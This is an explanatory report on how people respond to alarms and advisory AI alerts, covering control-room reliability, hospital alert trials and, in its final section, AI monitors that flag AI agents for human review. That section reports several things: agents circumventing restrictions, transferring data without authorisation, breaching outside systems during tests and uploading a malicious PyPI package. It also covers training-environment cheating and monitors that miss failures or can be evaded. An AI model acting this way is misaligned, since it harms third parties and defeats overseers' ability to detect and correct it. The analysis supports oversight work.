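Bridges and colleagues prefer to test operators' responses directly. At three chemical companies, supervisors and other staff handed randomly chosen operators a card describing an alarm and timed their response. In 98 drills covering 12 alarms, every operator responded correctly in time. If all the drills measure the same skill, as the companies believed, the failure rate is probably below about 3%. But no single alarm had more than 12 drills, and 12 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. It takes 29 successes in a row to show at that level that the rate is below 10%.

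The cards also left out the first step, getting the alarm to the operator, because an operator holding a card has already received the alarm. Logerot points out in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* that the instrument must be working, the alarm must not be disabled or suppressed, and some responses need two people to act correctly. If a nurse and a doctor must both respond, and each independently does so 90% of the time, the response works 81% of the time.

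### Several alarms at once

A drill usually presents one alarm, but many may sound together in an emergency. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) estimates how this affects an operator in a nuclear control room. In its model, the operator fails to respond to the first alarm they turn to 1 time in 10,000, and to the second 1 time in 1,000. The chance then doubles with each further alarm until the tenth, where it levels off at about 1 in 4. If nobody can predict which alarm the operator will turn to first, the chance of missing a particular one is roughly the average over all of them.

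| Alarms sounding together | Chance of missing a particular one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 11–15 | 10% |
| 21–40 | 20% |
| More than 40 | 25% |

Going from 5 alarms to 10 makes the operator about 17 times as likely to miss a particular one. When 10 alarms sound, the operator misses one of them about half the time.

Swain and Guttmann call these figures speculative. For several alarms, they put the true value anywhere from a tenth of the estimate to 10 times as much. The range is this wide partly to allow for operators who deliberately ignore alarms, as they believed some had in the Three Mile Island accident. In the model, any response counts as a success, even a wrong one, and all alarms are equally important. A history of false alarms could make the figure for a single alarm 10 or more times worse, although their evidence for this came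 from guard duty. The percentages are therefore unsuitable for a ward, but the chance of missing an alert plausibly still depends heavily on how many are waiting. A hospital should record how many unanswered alerts a nurse has at once as well as the total per shift.

An alarm that an operator has silenced but not dealt with is also hard to notice again. Swain and Guttmann estimated that an operator who is interrupted after silencing an alarm nearly always returns to it within a minute of finishing the other task. An operator who doesn't has only a 5% chance of noticing the alarm's light at each hourly check. They suggested that an unresolved alarm should start flashing again after a while.

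### The ward AI as a layer

The ward AI and the staff who respond to it can be treated as one layer. It works only if the AI detects the patient and somebody acts on the alert, so

PFD = 1 − *s·r*

where *s* is the AI's sensitivity and *r* is the chance that staff act on a correct alert. With a sensitivity of 80% and perfect staff, the PFD is 0.2 and the risk reduction factor is 5. If staff respond 90% of the time, which is HSE's typical figure for operators, the PFD is 0.28 and the factor is 3.6.

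Training staff cannot raise the factor above 5, because they cannot respond to an alert that never appears. To reach a factor of 10 with typical staff, the AI would have to detect every deteriorating patient. With staff who respond 99% of the time, it would still have to detect 91% of them.

The limit is lower still for some patients. The Massachusetts study of Epic's sepsis model found a sensitivity of 35% among patients under 34, so even staff who responded perfectly to every alert could reduce the risk by a factor of only 1.5. Testing the equipment more often, which might help with an unreliable sensor, will not help if the AI consistently misses a certain kind of patient.

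A factor of 3.6 falls within HSE's first class, but Bridges and colleagues would give the alert no credit because its PFD is above 0.1. The alert may still be worth having, since staff responding to it would reach 72% of deteriorating patients. But the hospital should not treat it as the main reason to believe patients are safe.

### Counting the same staff twice

The AI's alert and the staff's response must both work to save the patient, so their risk reduction factors can't be multiplied. If the AI has a factor of 5 (a PFD of 0.2) and the staff have a factor of 10 (a PFD of 0.1), the combined PFD is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28. On the example ward, the alert and response together would fail 56 of the 200 deteriorating patients. Multiplying the factors would give a total of 50, a PFD of 0.02 and only 4 failures, which would be right if either the alert or the response could save the patient alone.

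A less obvious version of the mistake is to credit the alert and response correctly, with a factor of 3.6, and then count the staff's own monitoring as a second layer. Staff without the AI miss 40% of deteriorating patients, which is a factor of 2.5. Multiplying the two gives about 9, which implies that 22 of the 200 patients go uncaught. But both layers depend on the same nurses, and a nurse who is too busy to answer an alert is probably too busy to notice the patient without one. Staff also tend to miss the same patients as the AI.

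The formula for *D*, the share of patients caught in time, avoids this because it uses the rates that staff achieve while working with the AI. The first three rows of the table assume that staff catch a quarter of the patients whose alerts they dismiss and half of those with no alert. The last row uses the overloaded staff from the original example, who catch only 40% of patients with no alert.

| Correct alerts that staff act on | Factor for the alert and response | Patients missed by every route, of 200 | Risk reduction compared with no AI |
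|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 20 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 32 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 56 | 1.4 |
| 40% (overloaded staff) | 1.5 | 96 | 0.8 |

The last column compares the misses with the 80 that occur without the AI. It is lower than the second column because staff already caught many of these patients. With overloaded staff, the ward misses 16 more patients than it did without the AI, even though the alert and response have a factor of 1.5, which looks like a modest benefit. A safety case that reports only the second column could make a harmful system look like a safeguard.

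Adding a second person reduces risk by less than it would if the two people failed independently, even if the second person is not already part of another layer. Swain and Guttmann assume that two operators watching the same panels are moderately dependent, meaning that if the first fails with probability *p*, the second fails with probability (1 + 6*p*)/7 when the first has failed. If each nurse alone fails to respond 10% of the time, the second fails about 23% of the time when the first has failed, so both fail 2.3% of the time, compared with 1% if they were independent. On the ward, the second nurse would raise the risk reduction factor for the alert and response from 3.6 to 4.6, still below the limit of 5 set by the AI's sensitivity.

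### Whether control-room figures apply elsewhere

HSE's figure of 1 failure in 10 is probably too optimistic for a ward. A control room operator sits near the alarm panel and often has a set action for each alarm, whereas a nurse moves between patients and has to work out what is wrong with each one. Also, 86% of the ward AI's alerts are false at setting A.

The industry's own rules support this objection. Bridges and colleagues accept a PFD of 0.1 on expert judgement alone only if the operator has at least 15 minutes and explicit instructions, can act without anyone else, and can see whether the action worked. Many ward alerts would not qualify because a nurse has to call a doctor, and some would fail the other conditions.

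Even within industry, the figures may not transfer from one plant to another. According to the Energy Institute, a simple task that fails 1 time in 10,000 in a laboratory could easily fail 1 time in 10 under stress or distraction. It also reports that none of the 72 methods identified in a review for HSE had been conclusively validated. It warns against taking error rates straight from tables, and notes that people tend to forget the caveats over time and treat an estimate as fact.

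These are good reasons not to copy the number, but the PFD is still useful if a hospital measures it locally. This may even be easier for hospitals than for chemical plants, which may need a particular alarm only once in several years and so have to rely on drills. The example ward has 160 correct alerts for every 10,000 patients at setting A. If staff act on 112 of them, the response rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 77%. If sensitivity is exactly 80%, the alert and response together reduce risk by a factor of between 2.0 and 2.6. The hospital would still need separate figures for nights and busy days.

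A hospital has no such data before it installs the AI, so published results from wards are a better starting point than HSE's figure. In nine of the studies in the review of rapid response systems described earlier, staff called for help late or not at all for 21% to 57% of patients who met the criteria. If staff failed to act on correct AI alerts equally often, the factor would be between 1.5 and 2.7.

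Local measurement is hardest where real events are rare, as with guns in schools. A school system could go years without a correct alert, so it would depend on drills, as a chemical plant does. Each drill should begin with an unexpected alert on the device that staff actually use, to test whether anyone notices it. Everyone who could send armed police would have to know about the drill beforehand or be kept out of it.

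## What trials show about people working with advisory AI

A hospital can't tell whether alerts help its patients just from how often staff act on correct ones, because the benefit also depends on what those actions achieve and what staff would have done without the alerts. Studies of advisory AI can be roughly ranked by how much they can show about this benefit.

### The ladder of evidence

| Kind of study | What it can measure | What it leaves open |
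|---|---|---|
| Test on past records | Sensitivity and false-alarm rate | Everything that staff do |
| Silent running | Accuracy on live data, and how many events staff catch without the AI | How staff respond to alerts |
| Simulation with users | How people judge good and bad advice on test cases | How they respond during real work |
| Before-and-after comparison | Outcomes in real use | Whether something else caused the change |
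| Randomised trial | Whether the alert changed outcomes in that setting | Usually why it did, and whether it would elsewhere |

An advisory system can be about as accurate in live use as it was on past data and still be of little help. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, studied software that analyses emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher to suspected cardiac arrests. It had recognised 84.1% of cardiac arrests in past calls and recognised 85.0% in live ones, with almost the same false-alarm rate. Yet dispatchers who saw its alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those who didn't.

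During silent running, the AI processes live data but nobody sees its alerts, so a hospital can also measure *h*, the share of events that staff catch unaided.

Before-and-after comparisons measure real outcomes, but they tend to make alerts look more effective than they are. For example, researchers have used several study designs to test alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* lists ten non-randomised studies, seven of which found that patients did better with alerts. The three earlier randomised trials it cites found less benefit and, in some cases, possible harm.

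The difference may arise partly because care was improving anyway. An alert can also change which patients a study counts. Suppose staff record 630 cases of kidney injury and 63 of those patients die, a death rate of 10%. If an alert prompts staff to record another 70 mild cases, and one of those patients dies, the death rate falls to about 9% even though the alert has saved nobody.

A comparison group helps with the first problem. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a Canadian study of CHARTwatch, which warns of patient deterioration on general medical wards. The researchers compared the change on those wards with that on specialist wards without alerts over the same period. This comparison accounts for trends shared by both kinds of ward, but not for trends that affect only the general wards.

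If a trial randomly assigns individual patients to have alerts or not, the same doctors treat both groups. Anything the doctors learn from the alerts also benefits patients without them, so the trial misses that part of the benefit. It will also miss some harms. If alerts take up doctors' time, for example, both groups suffer and the comparison shows no difference.

Randomising whole wards avoids most of this, but it takes many wards, and patients move between them. In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without the alert and the wards switch it on in a random order. This suits a hospital that eventually wants the alert everywhere. But more wards have the alert late in the trial than early on, so researchers have to separate the alert's effect from everything else that changed during the trial.

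### Kidney alerts that were right but didn't help

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) randomised 6,030 patients with kidney injury at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For about half of them, a pop-up appeared when a doctor or anyone else who could write orders opened the patient's record. It linked to a set of suggested tests but gave no advice specific to the patient.

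The alert applied a simple rule to a blood test and was nearly always right. The rule wrongly identified kidney injury in only 11 of the 6,030 patients, because of laboratory errors. But within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe injury.

Clinicians noticed the alerts. They recorded a diagnosis of kidney injury for 70% of patients with alerts and 63% of those without, and ordered intravenous fluids slightly more often for patients with alerts (38.4% against 34.8%). However, kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment, so doctors may not have been able to do much with an earlier warning.

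The overall result also hides a difference between hospitals. The table shows deaths within 14 days.

| | With alerts | Without alerts | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74–1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22–2.72) |

Wilson and colleagues think chance is an unlikely explanation for the extra deaths. The death rate without alerts matched the rate at the same two hospitals two years before the trial, so it was not unusually low. But they grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results, and there are many ways to divide six hospitals. Adjusting for how ill the patients were also reduced the relative risk to 1.58.

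They looked for a cause, but fluids, drugs, kidney consultations and the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths. They suggest that the alerts may have distracted staff from more important care or led them to act unnecessarily, and that larger hospitals may have systems that catch the resulting mistakes. They describe the finding as a hypothesis for further research.

Later evidence has not settled the matter. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with fewer deaths, though kidney injury worsened in fewer patients and more patients received dialysis.

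Pooling results can also hide harm while a trial is still running. This trial did not seek patients' consent, because an alert seemed unlikely to affect their welfare. An independent board reviewed the data four times during the trial, but it looked at all six hospitals together, so it could easily have missed harm at two small ones.

### An alert that was hard to ignore

If staff ignore alerts, one option is to make the alerts more forceful. Penn Medicine describes a trial led by Brian Strom that tried this for the blood thinner warfarin and a common antibiotic, which can cause serious bleeding when taken together. When a clinician tried to prescribe both, the software blocked the order unless the clinician confirmed the need for it by a deliberately inconvenient method. The comparison group had the hospitals' usual check, in which a pharmacist intervened.

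Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of the new alerts (111 of 194), against 14% (20 of 148) in the comparison group. But the university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had to wait for a drug they needed. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people".

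Clinicians would have given up about 26 of the 194 orders at the comparison group's rate. The alert therefore changed about 85 decisions and delayed needed treatment four times, or about once for every 21 decisions it changed. The trial was too small to measure how many bleeds the alert prevented, so it could not show whether that benefit outweighed the delays.

The trial also measured success poorly. A "desired response" meant not reordering the drug within 10 minutes, so a doctor who gave up on a drug the patient needed would have counted as a success. A safety case that relies on compliance with alerts has the same weakness. The ethics board had at first rejected the study because the alert's benefit seemed so obvious that withholding the alert would be unethical.

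*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts and found that almost all reported better prescribing. But in one of them, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten antibiotic courses in heart surgery.

### Dispatchers who did not follow the software

The Copenhagen trial randomised whether the dispatcher saw the software's alert. Among 654 confirmed cardiac arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with the alert and 90.5% without it. The result is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 7 percentage points. Dispatchers weren't noticeably faster with the alert either. On average, they recognised the cardiac arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared.

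The software mostly recognised cardiac arrests that dispatchers would have recognised anyway. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all cardiac arrests, but 90.5% of those in the trial's comparison group, which included only calls the software had flagged. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the trial excluded some calls, such as those where someone had already started resuscitation. Even if dispatchers had recognised every arrest the software flagged, the rate could have risen by only 9.5 points, less than the 10-point difference the researchers had planned the trial around.

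Dispatchers also had reason to distrust the alerts, since about 82% of them were false. But Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full emergency response, an increase of only 2.7% in such dispatches. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional cardiac arrest recognised, which may well be worthwhile when survival depends on minutes. The researchers regretted not giving the dispatchers more training.

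A more basic problem was that the servers were too small, so the software processed only 75% of calls. Software that recognises 85% of cardiac arrests in the calls it processes therefore recognises less than two thirds of them overall. A safety case has to include the unprocessed calls, which the comparison between dispatchers leaves out because only calls that the software had processed could enter the trial.

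Accurate alerts can also go to the wrong person. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a randomised trial by Bailey and colleagues (2013) at a US hospital, in which alerts went to the nurse manager. The alerts were highly specific for patients who went on to need intensive care or die, but patients with alerts did no better than those without. The manager may not have been able to change their treatment.

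### Sepsis alerts in Saudi Arabia

Two large trials have reported fewer deaths with alerts. The first, SCREEN, tested sepsis alerts in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The alert used a simple rule rather than machine learning, and appeared when at least two of three signs (breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state) were abnormal within 12 hours. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which wards switched the alert on at different times. Until a ward switched it on, the same rule ran there without showing alerts to staff.

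Critical Care Reviews gives the results for 60,055 admissions. In the group with alerts, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% in the group without. But after statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Both figures can be right only if patients in the alert group were at higher risk to begin with, so that about 3.7% of them would have died without alerts.

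That is plausible, because the alert periods came later and overlapped more with the pandemic. In the alert group, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% in the other group. But the benefit then appears only after statistical adjustment, and a slightly different model might give a different result. A physician writing in Sensible Medicine criticised the published paper for not discussing whether the effect was clinically as well as statistically significant, and for leaving the unadjusted difference out of its conclusions.

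The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The adjusted result amounts to one death prevented for every 206 patients screened, or about 143 deaths. Alerts appeared for about 4,300 patients, so they would have saved about one in 30 of them. Yet the change in treatment was fairly small. Among patients who met the rule, 14% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 7% when they could not. For new antibiotics, the figures were 81% and 72%. The alerts may also have saved patients by getting them the same treatment sooner.

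Some outcomes were worse with alerts. More patients needed the cardiac arrest team (1.0% vs. 0.6%), more started dialysis or similar treatment (4.5% vs. 3.6%), and slightly more caught *C. difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can cause. The first two differences shrank after adjustment but did not disappear.

If the benefit is real, the response procedure probably accounts for much of it. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the alert went to the patient's nurse and physician, who were trained to respond and were expected to acknowledge the alert and document what they did. Nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of the patients who triggered one, and physicians for 72%. The trial did not test what happens when a hospital adopts the rule without this procedure.

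### Making nurses' concern visible

The second trial tested CONCERN, a machine-learning system that looks for signs that nurses are worried. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to take extra measurements and write extra notes, but doctors may not notice the pattern. CONCERN turns the pattern into a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, which the whole team can see without being interrupted.

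*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomised 74 hospital units in two US health systems and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. There were 181 deaths among 33,024 stays with CONCERN and 265 among 27,869 without it. After adjustment, the risk of dying at any given time was 36% lower with CONCERN (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). Hospital stays were also shorter, and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more likely.

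The adjustment matters here too, because the units without CONCERN included 12 intensive-care units and those with it only 9. A larger problem is that the trial followed each patient only until the first serious event, so a patient who moved to intensive care unexpectedly and died there would count as a transfer, not a death. An alert that sent more patients to intensive care could therefore lower the number of recorded deaths even if just as many patients died.

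This probably does not explain the whole result. At the comparison group's rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It had 133 fewer deaths than that, but only 58 more transfers. Even if all the extra transferred patients later died, they would account for less than half of the difference in deaths.

Patients also moved between units with and without CONCERN. The analysis assigned each death to the unit where the patient had spent most of the 12-hour shift in which they died, so some deaths may have been counted against a unit that had provided little of the patient's care. A count of all deaths in hospital, grouped by the unit that first admitted the patient, would be more convincing.

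The hospitals kept the same rules for responding to deterioration in both groups, so it is easier than in the Saudi trial to attribute the results to the software and its display. Since the score depends on nurses' own behaviour, CONCERN may work mostly by getting doctors to act on what nurses already suspect. If so, it would help less where nurses are too busy to write extra notes, or where doctors already listen to them.

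### Software, people or procedure

A September 2026 review of randomised trials, *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues), found no clear advantage for any type of system. The odds of death with predictive models were an estimated 1.22 times those with standard care, with a plausible range of 0.61 to 2.31. For simple rules, the estimate was 0.91, with a range of 0.35 to 2.30. Yin and colleagues had very low confidence in all these comparisons.

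This does not contradict the two favourable trials. The analysis of deaths covered 13,716 observations, far fewer than either SCREEN or CONCERN, so it cannot have included either trial. Yin and colleagues excluded results that they could not put on a common scale or that measured deaths over a longer period. They also mention a later correction to the CONCERN trial. The review is better read as showing a shortage of comparable evidence than as showing that alerts do not work.

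Most trials compare usual care with a package of software, training and procedures, so they cannot isolate the effect of the software. A trial could isolate it by adding a third group of wards with the same training and response procedure but no AI. If those wards did as well as the wards with alerts, the hospital could skip the software and avoid its false alarms.

Other evidence on procedures comes mostly from studies of how care was delivered. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes Sepsis Watch, in which a rapid response nurse reviews the AI's output and escalates the case if needed. Patients received antibiotics sooner with this approach. The paper also describes five emergency departments that combined automated monitoring with nurse navigators and remote consultations. The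 share of sepsis cases that met a US standard of care rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. But that was a before-and-after comparison, and the kidney trial shows that more activity does not always improve outcomes.

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a randomised trial at several Korean hospitals. It is another stepped-wedge trial, so its result will also depend on how well the analysis accounts for changes over time.

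### Using a trial from another hospital

A good trial at one hospital shows that an alert can help given that hospital's staff and procedures. Its confidence interval accounts for chance variation among the trial's patients but not for differences between hospitals. In the kidney trial, six hospitals in one health system used the same software under the same protocol. The relative risk of death, dialysis or worsening injury was 0.80 at one teaching hospital and 1.49 at the two non-teaching ones. Some of that difference is probably due to chance, but no one could have predicted it from the software alone.

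The example ward shows how a result can fail to transfer. Suppose a trial is run at a hospital with the attentive staff described earlier, who catch 120 of 200 deteriorating patients without the AI and 144 with it. A second hospital has more nurses, who catch 140 of 200 without the AI and also 144 with it. The gain there is 4 patients instead of 24, which may not justify the false alarms.

A third hospital matches the first except that it has fewer doctors at night, so staff act on fewer alerts in time. At the trial hospital, staff act on 70% of correct alerts. If the other rates stay the same, the AI helps patients only if that figure is above 50%, and leaves them worse off if it is lower.

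Few hospitals could repeat the trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 72% in the share of deteriorating patients caught, a hospital would need about 240 such patients in each group. If 2% of ward patients deteriorate, that means about 24,000 ward patients in total, and more if the hospital randomised wards instead of patients. Measuring the response rate is much easier, since 160 correct alerts are enough to estimate it to within about 7 percentage points.

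A safety case can therefore use the trial to support the claim that the alert improves outcomes when staff respond in a certain way, and local measurements to show whether they do. The hospital should also compare itself with the trial on who receives the alert, what those people are allowed to do, how quickly treatment can start, and how many patients staff caught before the AI arrived. If the trial included training or a new response procedure, the hospital has to adopt that too or stop relying on the trial's result.

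Interpreting failed trials takes the same care. Copenhagen's dispatchers might have done better with more training and fewer false alarms, so the result counts more against that way of using the software than against the software itself. The harm at the two non-teaching hospitals is harder to set aside because nobody knows what caused it, so a small hospital cannot argue that its own procedures would prevent it. If the hospital still wants a kidney alert, it could first switch the alert on for a random half of its patients and compare deaths as it goes, although it would need many patients to detect a small or moderate effect.

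## AI systems that flag other AI systems for human review

AI developers use advisory AI to watch their own products. An AI agent can run code, browse websites and fill in forms without a person approving each step, so a second AI, the monitor, checks what the agent does. The monitor scores each action or piece of text for signs of harm and flags any that score above a threshold. A person then reads the record and decides whether to stop the agent, fix a fault or dismiss the flag. The monitor is advisory as long as it only flags and leaves these decisions to a person.

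Some monitors block actions as well as flag them. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, separates monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to break out of a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Only the alert is advisory, so a safety case should count the block as an automatic safeguard and count only what the person does after the alert as human review.

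The events these monitors look for are much rarer than patient deterioration on a hospital ward. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs (100 per million) and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002% (2 per million). The true rates may be higher, because these figures include only the cases that the monitoring caught.

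### A thousand flags a day

Suppose a company's AI agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. An AI monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore produces 9 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes about 84 person-hours.

Harmful actions are so rare that fewer than 1% of the monitor's flags are correct, even though it is an excellent detector by most standards. A flag multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by 900, compared with 8 for an alert at setting A on the example ward. For half the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless action in 110,000.

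A reviewer who reads flags for six hours a day gets through 72, so the company needs 14 reviewers on duty seven days a week. Each would see about two correct flags every three shifts. A reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99% of the time, so the share of correct decisions is almost useless for judging whether the review works.

If the company pays for only 20 hours of review a day, its staff can read 240 flags. If they chose these at random, they would read about two of the nine correct ones. Reading the highest-scoring flags first should do better, at least if the most harmful actions also get high scores.

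Even with enough staff, reviewers will fail to respond to some correct flags. If the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and reviewers recognise 90% of those flags as correct, together they catch 81% of harmful actions, which is a risk reduction factor of about 5. Reviewers may not be able to sustain that 90% when more than 99 of every 100 flags are false.

### Adding a second filter

Putting a second AI between the monitor and the human reviewers can reduce the reviewers' workload. The monitor uses little enough compute to check every action. The second AI is slower and reads each flagged action along with what happened before and after it. Only the flags it passes on reach a person.

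Suppose the second stage passes on 90% of the correct flags it receives and 5% of the false ones. The table compares this arrangement with raising the monitor's threshold instead. The second and fourth rows assume that the monitor's scores follow bell curves that fit its original performance.

| Arrangement | Correct flags reaching a person | False flags reaching a person | Review hours a day | Harmful actions missed, of 10 |
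|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 9.0 | 1,000 | 84 | 1.0 |
| One stage with a higher threshold | 7.3 | 90 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Two stages | 8.1 | 50 | 5 | 1.9 |
| Two stages with a lower first threshold | 8.6 | 160 | 14 | 1.4 |

The second stage cuts the reviewers' work by about 94%, but nearly doubles the number of harmful actions that nobody reviews. Raising the threshold instead would save less time and miss more harmful actions. The company can recover some of the misses by lowering the first threshold, since the second stage removes most of the extra false flags. It cannot recover all of them, because the second stage only checks actions that the first stage flagged.

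Anthropic used a filter like this on a much larger scale in 2026. In July it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic later explained that its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did in each run. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, and found a fourth incident, from January.

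Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. At five minutes per transcript, people would have needed about 767,000 hours, or roughly 380 working years, to review the 9.2 million.

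The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring but weak evidence that it would find unknown ones. At the 95% confidence level, finding four out of four is consistent with a search that misses as many as 53% of such incidents. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. An incident with none of the signs the first stage looked for would be among the 472 million transcripts that the second stage never read.

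The fourth incident also shows that a monitor, like the emergency-call software in Copenhagen, can detect problems only in the activity it covers, however sensitive it is. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### When reviewers dismiss correct flags

Anthropic's account of its training problems is one of the few in which a developer describes what its reviewers did with flags. The company trains models partly on environments, which are tasks that a model practises by trial and error. Some have flaws that let a model earn a reward by cheating, and Anthropic thinks training on these makes models more willing to do harm in pursuit of a task. Automated checks flag suspect environments, and a person decides whether each flag is right.

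By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and problems were growing faster than it could filter or fix them. In April it froze all changes for about a month. During the freeze it flagged problems, from cheating to broken tasks, in more than 10% of the environments in use, and put those environments back only after fixing them.

In some cases, reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic did not say how often this happened. Overload seems a more likely explanation than the rarity of real problems, because more than one environment in ten had a problem, about 10,000 times the share of harmful actions in the invented example. The people who build environments may also have had reasons to want them back in use, though Anthropic did not say who dismissed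 the flags.

Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This should prevent some wrong dismissals, but each review may take longer, which could lengthen a queue that was already too long. The company also expects to work more closely with the environments' owners to make the flags more precise, which would reduce false flags and the temptation to dismiss correct ones.

### How this differs from a hospital ward

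Agents produce output much faster than people can read it. At ten seconds per action, reading all 1,000,000 actions in the example would take nearly 2,800 hours of work a day. A ward has a limited number of beds, but a company can double its agents' activity by buying more computing power. The number of flags then doubles too, unless the monitor improves.

Harm can also happen before anyone reads the flag, because software can do damage quickly. In 2012, a faulty release of ordinary software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. If reviewers read flags only during the day, a flag raised at midnight might wait eight hours or more. Their response may still prevent a repeat, but a safety argument can't count it as protection against the first loss. The same rule applies to a control-room alarm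 that leaves operators too little time to act.

Automatically blocking the action solves the timing problem. But at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the monitor in the example would also interrupt about 1,000 harmless actions a day, so the company would have to consider these interruptions when it sets the threshold.

A monitor may also share the blind spots of the AI it watches, especially if the two are similar models or the monitor relies on that AI's own explanation. In one of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and fifteen systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

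Anthropic later ran several monitors on the transcripts. Those that examined the models' reasoning for sabotage and severe recklessness would have caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 one, because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but they were built after the incidents and have not yet been shown to catch a kind of failure that nobody anticipated.

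People at Anthropic seem to have made a similar mistake. In July the company said the models carried out the attacks because they believed their targets were part of the exercise. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Human review is therefore a weak check if the reviewer sees mainly the agent's own account. Network records would be more independent, and Anthropic now advises outside testers to monitor network activity as well as the model's reasoning and actions. Monitoring is also less reliable if an agent tries to avoid it. METR found several new weaknesses when it tested OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

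It is also harder to confirm whether a flag about an AI agent was correct than whether a medical alert was. If a nurse dismisses an alert about a deteriorating patient, the patient usually gets visibly worse within hours or days. But reviewers can still disagree about whether an agent behaved dangerously after a long investigation. Anthropic reran models from selected points in the transcripts with altered evidence, and examined their internal activity, before it changed its view of the incidents. A company cannot investigate a thousand flags a day this way, so most of its records of "correct" and "false" flags will reflect one reviewer's opinion after a few minutes. A monitor tuned on those records could learn to repeat the reviewers' mistakes.

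Reviewers also seldom learn what the monitor missed. In the example, one harmful action a day goes unflagged among about 999,000 others. If staff read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged actions a day, they would find a harmful one about once every three years. Reviewers may not even notice that a monitor has stopped working, since a lack of flags looks the same as good behaviour. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks.

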